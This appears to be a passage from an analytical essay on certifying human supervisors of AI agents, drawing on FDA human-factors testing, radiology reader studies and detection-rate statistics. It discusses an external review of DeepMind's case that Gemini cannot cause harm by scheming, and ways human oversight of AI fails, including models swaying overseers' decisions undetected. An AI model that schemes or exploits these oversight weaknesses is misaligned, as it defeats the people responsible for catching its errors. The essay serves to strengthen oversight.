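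Their template for documenting all this has three parts. The first describes the work being overseen: the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second describes the oversight itself, layer by layer, under the headings of task, technology, personnel and organisation. The third sets out how each layer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. A condensed version of the head-scan example looks like this:

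| Layer | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologists who report the scans | The AI's flags, highlighted regions and confidence scores, compared with the scan and the patient's history | Override or ignore the AI, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team or neurosurgeons |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after any incident | Have the model retrained, change the interface or the protocol, suspend the tool |
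| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm to patients and departures from the approved use | Require retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its approval |

The completed form also records how each layer can fail. For example, radiologists under time pressure may trust the AI too much, and a safety team that relies on averages may miss clinically important errors.

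Filling in the template can expose problems early. In the hiring example, it showed that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. The insulin example raises a harder problem, which Gaube and colleagues do not spell out. The real-time overseer is usually the patient, but the pump often adjusts the dose while they sleep, and a serious overdose can make them lose consciousness when supervision is most needed.

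But a completed template isn't yet a testable claim. The head-scan example requires expertise in reading head scans and lists high workload as a constraint, but it doesn't specify how many scans are too many or what share of the AI's errors a radiologist should catch. A department could fill in every box accurately and its radiologists could still miss most of those errors. The template is a good way to find out what a supervisor specification must cover, but the workload limits and catch rates have to come from tests.

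### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

An argument about an AI model can contain a hidden claim about its supervisors. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

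The first step relies on oversight, because DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight of their staff has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, and that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. A model that nobody is watching needs no stealth. The claim therefore depends on the supervisor, although it looks like a claim only about what Gemini can do.

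*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another, and at this stage they already noted confusion about whether it argued from inability or from control. They then checked its scope, logic and evidence using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases. DeepMind had not described the whole system around the model, so the reviewers wrote their own description, with eleven components including the people who set tasks and those who review the results. They also worked out ways the model could cause severe harm.

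Finally, they wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. One of them attacks the reliance on human oversight, on five grounds:

- DeepMind did not specify the oversight. The safety case leaves out who reviews what, who can approve an action, how quickly someone can intervene and how they would shut the model down.
- DeepMind asserted that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, without demonstrating it. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers also cite the Société Générale case.
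- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster and at greater scale, many copies can share the same flaw, and they may produce more than people can review or work that reviewers can't follow.
- Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the safety case assumes, because companies gain from relaxing it and people come to trust the AI.
- Human overseers fail in predictable ways, such as automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking), alert fatigue and susceptibility to manipulation. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

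The reviewers add that the arrangement may not be stable. If AI helps write the software that will later monitor AI, a flaw in the model can carry over into its oversight.

The first ground seems strongest to me, because nobody can test whether an arrangement works if nobody has described it. The historical cases carry less weight. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls short of that threshold, though CrowdStrike's, estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, exceeds it. Both were accidents. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls without any stealth, but not how often a model that intended harm would find such a change.

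DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they started and was able to comment on a draft. The exchange went no further, and the reviewers describe their work as a first response. The closest thing to a reply is in the original safety case, where DeepMind listed several of these weaknesses, including that companies might trust AI more than people and oversee it less. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither measured the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

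To repair the argument, DeepMind would need something like the billing specification for each group of Google staff who use the model. The reviewers ask for the material it would draw on: descriptions of the oversight, sample logs, near-misses and proof that the controls were operating in the setting the case covers. They also distinguish between whoever sets the task, whoever reviews the output and whoever has the authority to block it or take the system offline. A specification that names only whoever reviews the output may leave nobody with the power to stop the model.

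### When claimed oversight is not oversight

Manheim and Homewood use *control* for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and *oversight* mainly for detecting and correcting failures and giving people reasons to avoid them. Both need someone or something that can recognise a failure. A second reviewer may catch an error that the first missed through carelessness, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them understands the system well enough to recognise the error. Prevention also requires reviewers to act before the harm occurs.

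Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, often don't meet these conditions. Manheim and Homewood's example is a language model that changes the code of a complex system. Programmers can test each change, but they cannot meaningfully oversee the changes in real time, because even the developers of such systems often don't understand what a change will do. Frontier models may also fail in ways nobody has thought of.

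Much of the claimed oversight of these models is therefore not oversight in any useful sense, because nobody has shown that the reviewer or committee can detect the failures that matter. Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on whoever claims oversight. They want developers to document, for each method, when it acts, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it needs, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Without this, they argue, outsiders cannot tell a claim of oversight from "safety-washing", a show of safety that gives false assurance.

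The safety case can answer part of this objection by claiming less. The billing supervisors only have to notice that a change will delete 40,000 records, which the preview shows, and don't have to foresee every effect of the agent's code. Wrong charges are closer to Manheim and Homewood's hard case, so the specification guarantees only 60% for them. Manheim and Homewood are themselves hopeful about supervising limited and well-understood systems.

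Automation may solve another part of the problem. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, which suggests that a second AI can help where human supervisors are tired or have too much to review. But the researchers already knew that those commands were dangerous. Understanding large amounts of AI-written code and AI-run experiments is harder, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on how to scale up human oversight for this task.

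The objection about unforeseen failures still holds, because a certifier cannot seed an error that nobody has imagined, so no specification can include a reliable detection rate for it. The provider can still design the system to limit the damage. If no single change can affect more than 100 records, and the company can restore any record from the previous day's backup, the company will probably lose a day's work to an unforeseen error in one change, whether or not the supervisor notices it in time.

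## Testing with representative users, as for medical devices

The detection rates in a supervisor specification have to come from tests with people like those who will do the supervising. Makers of medical devices sold in the United States already run similar tests on products such as infusion pumps. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, recommends a method in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The method ends with *human-factors validation*, which tests whether the intended users can use the finished product safely in realistic conditions. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a manufacturer may choose another method that satisfies the law.

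Device makers mostly test whether people can operate a device, while the certifier of a supervised AI wants to know whether people catch the AI's mistakes. FDA's definition of a use error also covers missed mistakes, because it includes a failure to act that could cause harm, unless a device failure is the only cause. If an AI proposes a wrong dose and a nurse approves it, the approval counts as a use error because the AI's failure was not the only cause.

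### From user groups to critical tasks

The manufacturer starts by describing who will use the device, where, and through what interface. FDA treats groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. Nurses and untrained family members who use the same pump are therefore separate groups. The environment includes anything that could make the device harder to use, such as dim light or several alarms at once. The interface includes the instructions and training as well as the screen.

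The manufacturer then carries out a use-related risk analysis, dividing the use of the device into tasks and considering what the user could get wrong in each one and what harm could follow. FDA's example for a blood glucose meter has seven tasks, starting with inserting a test strip. The last three tasks (reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do about it) most resemble a supervisor's work.

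A *critical task* is one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. FDA excludes probability from this definition, arguing that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and that many use errors can't be anticipated without watching people use the device. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a potentially lethal mistake out of the test just because it seems unlikely.

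### Formative studies and the validation test

While the design can still change, the manufacturer runs *formative studies* to find problems. These studies are often small and informal. Participants can use a mock-up and think aloud, and they can include the manufacturer's own employees. FDA warns that these participants may be better trained or more careful than real users, so a formative study is a poor guide to how often problems will occur in use.

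The validation test has stricter rules:

- *Participants* represent the real users. The manufacturer's employees can't take part unless all the users are employees.
- *Tasks* include all the critical ones. The manufacturer defines success for each task in advance.
- *The interface* is the final version, with the final instructions.
- *Conditions* are realistic. Nobody asks participants to think aloud, because real users don't.
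- *Training* resembles what real users will get. If most of them will get none, the participants get none.
- *A gap* separates the training from the test, because people forget. An hour is enough in some cases, and others need a day or more.

Observers record errors and *close calls*, in which a participant gets into difficulty but recovers before harm occurs. They use open questions to test knowledge they cannot observe, such as whether a nurse knows a device is dangerous in an oxygen-rich room. Afterwards they interview every participant.

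FDA considers a validation test invalid if the participants' training differs from that of real users. This rule would be easy to break with an AI system. A provider might explain its agent's typical errors to participants in the morning and test them in the afternoon, while its customers' staff get only a short video.

### Tracing errors to their causes

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The manufacturer learns from interviews that the options on the screen confused them. Two other participants, who made no error, say the options confused them too. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake. An error count alone would have missed two of the five confused people and would not have shown what to change.

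A user's error may also stem from earlier problems with the device. In another example, a device has given so many false alarms that the user ignores a genuine warning that it is overheating. FDA's possible remedies include fewer false alarms as well as better instructions and training. Users could similarly stop paying attention to an AI agent's approval requests if it asks them to approve hundreds of harmless commands.

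FDA sets no numerical pass mark, because it uses the test mainly to find and fix the parts of the interface that cause errors. The results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or reduce. A single dangerous error among 15 participants can therefore force a redesign. But a device can pass even if several participants make the same error. In FDA's example, they skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, even though they have read the warning, because "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept this risk because another redesign probably wouldn't help and the device's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. It would not accept a promise of extra training without data showing that the training works.

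This approach suits a manufacturer who is improving a design, but it can't establish a detection rate. Supervisors might miss half of an AI's errors even with the best possible screen. A certifier should therefore trace errors to their causes, as the FDA recommends, and compare the test results with the rates in the supervisor specification.

### What 15 people can show

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, and more for some types of device. It reissued the guidance in August as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The human-factors firm Research Collective reports that FDA lists three changes: new definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of a report template. None concerns the number of participants. The consultancy Emergo by UL, in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices*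 (2026), also considers the core expectations unchanged.

The number 15 rests largely on a 2003 study by Faulkner, which FDA summarises. Sixty people used the same software, and Faulkner compared samples of different sizes drawn from them. On average, samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems, and the worst of 100 samples found 90%. Samples of 5 people found 86% on average, and the worst found 55%. Doubling the sample from 15 to 30 raised the average by less than two percentage points. FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and doubts that anyone could calculate the "correct" number for a particular device, since users and problems vary so much.

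The problems in Faulkner's software must have been fairly common for 5 people to find 86% of them. Rare problems are harder to find. If a problem trips each user with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it appears at least once among *n* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 15 users this gives:

| Share of users whom the problem trips | Probability that it appears at least once |
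|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

An approval screen that misleads one supervisor in 20 therefore has a 46% chance of getting through the test without misleading anyone.

A perfect result still says something about the success rate. If the true rate is *p*, all *n* participants succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that is compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

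*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes, with no failures | Success rate of at least |
|---|---|
| 15 out of 15 | 82% |
| 20 out of 20 | 86% |
| 29 out of 29 | 90% |
| 59 out of 59 | 95% |
| 299 out of 299 | 99% |

With one failure among 15, the bound drops to 72%. The calculation assumes independent results. Four decisions by each of 15 people don't count as 60 independent results, because someone who misses one error may be more likely to miss the others.

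A certifier who demands a perfect result will also reject many adequate supervisors. If the certifier wants to establish a detection rate of 90% and the true rate is 95%, all 29 people in the test will succeed only 23% of the time. An 80% chance of passing requires a true rate above 99%. A larger test that allows a few misses would reject fewer of these adequate supervisors.

### What manufacturers send to FDA

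A manufacturer doesn't have to send every test to FDA. In May 2026, FDA issued final guidance on what to include in an application to market a device, and it put the guidance into effect on 1 August. The official notice, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), describes it as a complement to the older guidance on how to do the work. It has three submission categories:

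| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device, with no change that affects its use | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there is good reason not to submit a new test | The same, plus the reasons and a description of the users, the interface and known problems |
| 3 | FDA needs to see a validation test | A full report with the risk analysis and the test results |

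The manufacturer finds the right category by answering up to four questions, which FDA calls decision points:

- **A.** Is this a modification of an existing device? If so, go to B. If not, go to C.
- **B.** Does the modification change the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? If not, the device is in Category 1. If so, go to C.
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the modification add or affect any? If not, the device is in Category 2. If so, go to D.
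- **D.** Should the manufacturer submit validation data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and how well existing risk controls work? If so, the device is in Category 3. If not, it is in Category 2.

Point D is new. In the 2022 draft, a "yes" at C led straight to Category 3 (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). A manufacturer can now argue that its device has critical tasks but does not need to submit a test. FDA gives the example of a new blood lancet that is simple and resembles lancets already on the market. An infusion pump whose monochrome display is replaced with a touchscreen belongs in Category 3, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors. The maker of a modified device can also submit a rationale instead of a new test if its risk controls still work, but the guidance recommends "objective evidence"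 for this (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*).

This leaves a lot to judgement. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA event in July, FDA staff said that the considerations in D carry different weights for different devices. They also declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface. Lenz asks whether a history of safe use could excuse even a complex interface, and advises companies to have their test results ready in case FDA wants them. The categories affect only the paperwork. FDA staff confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device.

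An approval screen for a new AI-controlled infusion pump would probably fall into Category 3. Approving doses is a critical task, FDA lists monitoring as an example of complexity, and such screens have little history of safe use.

FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Under the draft, people who interpret a device's output count as users. The manufacturer should state these users' qualifications or clinical role where relevant, and should also explain how the output will inform clinical work and how much the device automates compared with current care. A radiologist who only reads an AI's report would therefore belong in the validation test, even if a technician operates the machine. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that FDA had made finalising it a top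 priority for the following 12 months.

### Testing an approval screen

The provider of the billing agent from the earlier example could use the same method. Its main user group is engineers who know the billing system. If engineers from other teams approve changes at night, they are a second group and need their own 15 participants, because they may not recognise a wrong charge. Part of the risk analysis might look like this:

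| Task | Possible error | Possible harm | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read how many records will change | Takes 40,000 for 40 | The company loses customer data | Yes |
| Check who gains access | Mistakes a large group for a small one | Outsiders see private data | Yes |
| Compare prices before and after | Overlooks a misplaced decimal point | Customers pay ten times too much | Yes |
| Approve or reject | Presses "approve" out of habit | Any of the above | Yes |
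| Add a note to the log | Leaves it blank | Later reviewers know less | No |

Suppose the provider first shows a mock-up to six engineers, and four of them read the agent's own summary and skip the preview. The provider moves the summary to the bottom of the screen. It then recruits 15 engineers who don't work for it and gives them the one-day course. Two days later, each of them reviews 25 changes in about two hours, with ordinary interruptions. Three of the changes are harmful, one of each kind. The results (again invented) are:

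| Harmful change | Engineers who stopped it | Rate in the specification | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys records | 15 of 15 | 95% | 82% |
| Gives wrong access | 13 of 15 | 90% | 64% |
| Sets wrong charges | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% |

In interviews, both engineers who approved the wrong access said they thought a group called "all staff" meant the billing staff, when it meant the whole company. The provider can display how many people will gain access, then test that part again. Of the six who missed the wrong charge, four say the preview showed prices without tax, so they could not see the error and training would not have helped. The other two were answering messages at the time, so the provider should look at interruptions as well as the screen.

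But the test doesn't establish any of the three rates in the specification. If supervisors performed only at the lower bounds, about 5.5 harmful changes would get through per 10,000 actions, but the provider's claim allows only 3. The true figure is probably lower, since all three rates are unlikely to be at their lower bounds together. To establish even the 95% rate for destroyed records, the provider would need to test 59 engineers without a single miss. It could instead make a weaker claim or rely more on backups.

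The engineers also reviewed 22 correct changes each, or 330 in total, so the provider can calculate the false-override rate. Another difficulty is that 12% of the changes in the test were harmful, compared with 1.5% in real use. Participants may look harder once they have found the first harmful change.

### Where the method strains

FDA's method relies on a list of critical tasks. The billing agent's provider can write one because every dangerous change goes through the same database interface. An assistant that handles a person's email, files and bank account has no single point that all dangerous actions must pass through. Its provider could group actions by their consequences, such as deleting, disclosing or paying, and test examples from each group. This would still miss harms that fit none of the groups, such as a polite, accurate email that commits the user to a bad contract. FDA is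 still working out how to handle open-ended systems, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which it said might pose unique risks (FDA, 2026).

An AI system's outputs can also vary from one run to the next. In *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar* (2026), Davis, Forton and Henry recommend treating outputs like alarms, where manufacturers test only representative ones from each category. This makes testing manageable, but alarms in the same category tend to look alike, whereas one wrong AI explanation can be far more convincing than another, so the examples should include some errors that experts find hard to spot. The provider also has to choose between showing everyone the same errors, which makes it easier to trace causes, and showing different ones, which covers more of what the AI might do. If all 15 engineers catch the same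 deleted table, the provider still knows little about whether they would catch other deletions.

People outside the intended group may use the system too. FDA expects manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, including use by people the device was not designed for. It also wants test participants to live in the United States, because different clinical practices or units of measurement elsewhere could affect the results. A certifier who tests with experienced billing engineers likewise learns little about a start-up where the founder approves every change between meetings. The provider can reduce this problem by letting only people who have passed the course approve changes. For a general-purpose assistant that anyone can use, it is hard to say whom the 15 participants should represent.

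Finally, the model may change after the test. In one of FDA's examples for Category 1, a manufacturer improves the detection algorithm in software that helps doctors find lesions in the digestive tract. The interface stays the same, so the manufacturer submits no new human-factors test. But the algorithm's errors may have changed. Suppose the old version missed 10 lesions in every 100 and doctors noticed 8 of those, while the new version misses 5 but doctors notice 2, because the rest are flat and hard to see. Patients would then leave with 3 undetected lesions per 100 instead of 2. Davis and colleagues recommend checking periodically whether new or modified outputs call for further validation. For a supervisor-relative claim, that check should include the errors the new version makes, even if the interface hasn't changed.

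## Measuring how safety differs from one supervisor to another

In the invented test of the billing agent, 13 of 15 engineers stopped the change that gave the wrong people access. Perhaps all 15 are equally able and two happened to miss the error, or perhaps 13 would always catch such an error and two never would. In the second case, a company that employed only those two would have no protection against this error, however good the average. A certifier therefore needs to know how much supervisors differ, and why.

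### Recognising errors and being willing to object

One supervisor may stop more harmful actions than another because they recognise harm better or because they object more readily. *Signal detection theory* separates these causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Signal Detection Theory* applies it to any judgement made from noisy evidence, such as whether a defendant is guilty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for errors in an AI's output.

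Suppose each action gives the supervisor an impression of how suspicious it is. For correct actions, these impressions vary around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For harmful actions, they vary in the same way around a higher value, *d*′. The supervisor objects whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. The detection rate *d* is then the share of harmful actions above the threshold, and the false-override rate *f* is the share of correct actions above it. A certifier can work backwards from the two rates:

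*d*′ = *Z*(*d*) − *Z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*d*) + *Z*(*f*)]

*Z* converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so *Z*(50%) is 0 and *Z*(84%) is about 1. A high *d*′ means the supervisor distinguishes harmful actions from correct ones well, and a high *c* means they are reluctant to object. Psychologists often call *d*′ "sensitivity", but radiologists use that word for the detection rate.

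The strict and lax supervisors from the first example differ in both respects. The last two rows of this table show what the lax supervisor could achieve by objecting more readily, without getting any better at recognising harm:

| Supervisor | Detection rate | False-override rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Lax | 40% | 0.1% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Lax, objecting more | 70% | 1% | 2.8 | 0.9 |
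| Lax, objecting more still | 80% | 2.3% | 2.8 | 0.6 |

In the last row, only 10 of the 50 harmful actions get through, so the claim holds, but the supervisor wrongly stops about 230 actions per 10,000 instead of 10. With the earlier weights (100 units for a missed harmful action and 1 for a wrongly stopped correct one), residual harm falls from about 3,010 units to 1,230. The easiest remedy for this supervisor may therefore be to change the instructions or incentives rather than to add training.

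A supervisor who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a certifier should always report the false-override rate alongside it, even if they doubt that real impressions follow bell curves. The formulas also fail when a supervisor catches everything or never objects wrongly, as often happens in small tests, because *Z* is then infinite.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that measuring how well a supervisor detects them requires a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a larger share of women than men, but treats equally qualified candidates alike. A supervisor who objects has made a correct detection if fairness means equal rejection rates, but a false override if it means treating equally qualified candidates alike, so the certifier has to choose the standard before the test.

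A supervisor's willingness to object also depends on the workplace. Gaube and colleagues note that the negative consequences people expect from errors and from interventions influence how they interpret warning signs, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. A supervisor who objected freely in a laboratory may therefore object less when each rejection delays a colleague.

The display can have a similar effect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people who worked alone, which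 changed the mix of their errors. People who explored the evidence needed roughly as much of it to accept a theme as those who worked alone, but they took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw a recommendation.

Participants who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different from those of other participants. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. This slightly overstates the result, since all their participants were laypeople. Still, a certifier who measured only accuracy would have missed the change in thresholds.

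### Every reader reads every case

Makers of radiology software use *multi-reader multi-case* studies to account for differences between users. The readers are usually radiologists and the cases are patients' scans. In a *fully crossed* study, every reader reads every case, so no reader looks worse because they got harder scans. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities, says this design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

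As in human-factors validation, the readers should represent the intended users. They normally read the cases with and without the software. If they read the same case twice, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that they forget it. The confidence intervals should account for differences between readers as well as between cases. FDA prefers a main measure based on the *ROC curve*, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It also wants both rates at the threshold clinicians would use. For a supervisor-relative claim, these two rates matter more because residual harm depends on where supervisors set their threshold.

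Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, used this design in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it after a month's break.

| Readers | Cancers found, without AI → with AI | False alarms, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% → 61.6% | 5.4% → 3.7% |
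| 4 senior residents | 55.4% → 64.1% | 3.3% → 3.3% |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% → 70.5% | 4.0% → 3.0% |

Without AI, the senior residents found slightly fewer cancers than the juniors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their *d*′, calculated with the formula, is about 2.0, against 1.8 for the juniors. Ranking the groups by detection rate alone would wrongly put the juniors first, although the gap in *d*′ is small and may be due to chance.

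Every radiologist read without AI first, so practice might explain part of the improvement. The FDA recommends randomising the order for this reason. The table also doesn't show how well radiologists supervise the software, because finding a cancer the AI flagged counts the same as finding one it missed. To measure supervision, a certifier would count how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong and how often they overruled it when it was right.

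### Why more cases cannot replace more supervisors

If a certifier treats the readers in such a study as *fixed*, the result applies only to those individuals. Treating them as *random*, meaning as a sample from a larger population, extends the result to similar people who were not in the study. A certificate for a product that many companies will buy needs the second kind of result.

The second kind requires a larger study. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, worked out how many cases a study would need to detect a modest difference between two kinds of heart scan. It would need 126 cases with five fixed readers, but 213 with five random readers and 170 with six. With three random readers, even 2,000 cases weren't enough. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general.

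Extra cases reduce only the uncertainty about each individual. In a numerical example from *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the number of cases halves the variance due to measurement error but leaves the variance between readers unchanged.

The same applies to seeded tests. Let *n* supervisors each face *k* seeded errors, chosen separately for each person. If their true detection rates have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the measured average is

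SE = √( σ²/*n* + [μ(1 − μ) − σ²] / (*n* × *k*) )

Only the second term shrinks as *k* grows. With μ at 0.80 and σ at 0.10:

| Supervisors | Seeded errors each | Decisions in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.022 |

With five supervisors, the standard error never falls below 0.10/√5, or about 0.045. Even with unlimited seeded errors, a typical 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 68% to 92%. The certifier can estimate the average much more precisely from 500 decisions split among 50 people than from 5,000 split among five.

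A test that gives each supervisor few errors to detect exaggerates the differences between supervisors. If every supervisor had a true detection rate of exactly 80% and faced 20 errors, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.09 by chance. If their true rates varied around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 0.13. The certifier has to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the scores before concluding anything about the weakest supervisors, and needs enough errors per person for the subtraction to be reliable.

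### The average supervisor or the weak one

With a mean detection rate of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the supervisor at the 5th percentile catches

0.80 − 1.645 × 0.10 = 0.64

of the errors. Missed errors rise from 20% to 36%. When the agent attempts 50 harmful actions, 10 get through on average, which just satisfies the claim, but 18 get through under this weak supervisor. (A bell curve allows impossible rates above 100%. A distribution that stays below 100% puts the 5th percentile slightly lower, at about 61%.)

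The average across supervisors is the right figure if the certifier cares about total harm and each supervisor handles a similar share of the work. An insurer covering hundreds of deployments might reasonably use it. But a small company may have only one supervisor, and its customers don't benefit from better supervisors elsewhere. If one missed error could be catastrophic, the certifier should also look at the results for the weakest supervisors, because they are the most likely to miss it.

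Many deployments fall between these cases. If a company shares the work equally among four randomly chosen supervisors, the standard deviation of the team's average is 5 points instead of 10. A team at the 5th percentile then catches about 72%. Sharing the work doesn't help if the company puts its weakest supervisor on every night shift, or pays so little that all four are weak.

Educational testing has long set standards by reference to borderline candidates rather than average ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how likely a minimally competent candidate is to get each question right. The sum of their estimates is the pass mark. A certifier could similarly ask what detection rate the AI system needs from a supervisor who only just meets the specification.

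Estimating how safe a system is with its weakest supervisors takes more people than estimating the average. A certifier needs 59 randomly chosen supervisors to be 95% sure that at least one is in the bottom 5%, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. A certifier who can't test that many should either assume a particular distribution across supervisors and state that assumption, or recruit supervisors who are likely to be weak.

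The certificate should state whether its limit applies to the average across qualified supervisors or to a given share of them. In the example, it is true that "on average across qualified supervisors, at most 10 harmful actions get through", but false that "at most 10 get through for at least 95% of qualified supervisors".

### A test with 36 programmers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to measure such differences. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they didn't notice that they weren't checking until something went visibly wrong. One said that a made-up article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it".

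In the main experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a *silent defect* that passed the automated checks in two, and had a visible defect that failed them in two. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. After the first three tasks, they saw how well they had done.

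The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Programmers with more experience of Python did better:

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginner and advanced groups are small. The beginners' rate corresponds to fixing 2 of 12 defects, so two more fixes would have doubled it. Even if every task counted as independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 2–48% for beginners and 29–82% for advanced programmers. The trend across all three groups is statistically significant, but these rates are too uncertain to put in a supervisor specification. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

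Participants rarely failed through doing nothing:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in a different way. The largest drop in participants was between those who checked anything at all and those who checked something relevant. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have. A deployer's log might record that a supervisor ran three tests, but not whether any of them could have revealed the error.

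A deployer also can't find its weak supervisors by asking them how sure they are. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. The time participants spent was more informative, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed.

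A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and the catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. To be safe, a certifier should avoid putting a seeded error right after a visible failure, where it might be easier to catch than usual.

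Success rates varied as much between defects as between participants. Nine of the 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one noticed that the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. A provider could therefore make the same supervisors look very good or very bad by choosing which errors to seed. The certifier should choose them instead, or draw them at random from the AI's known errors.

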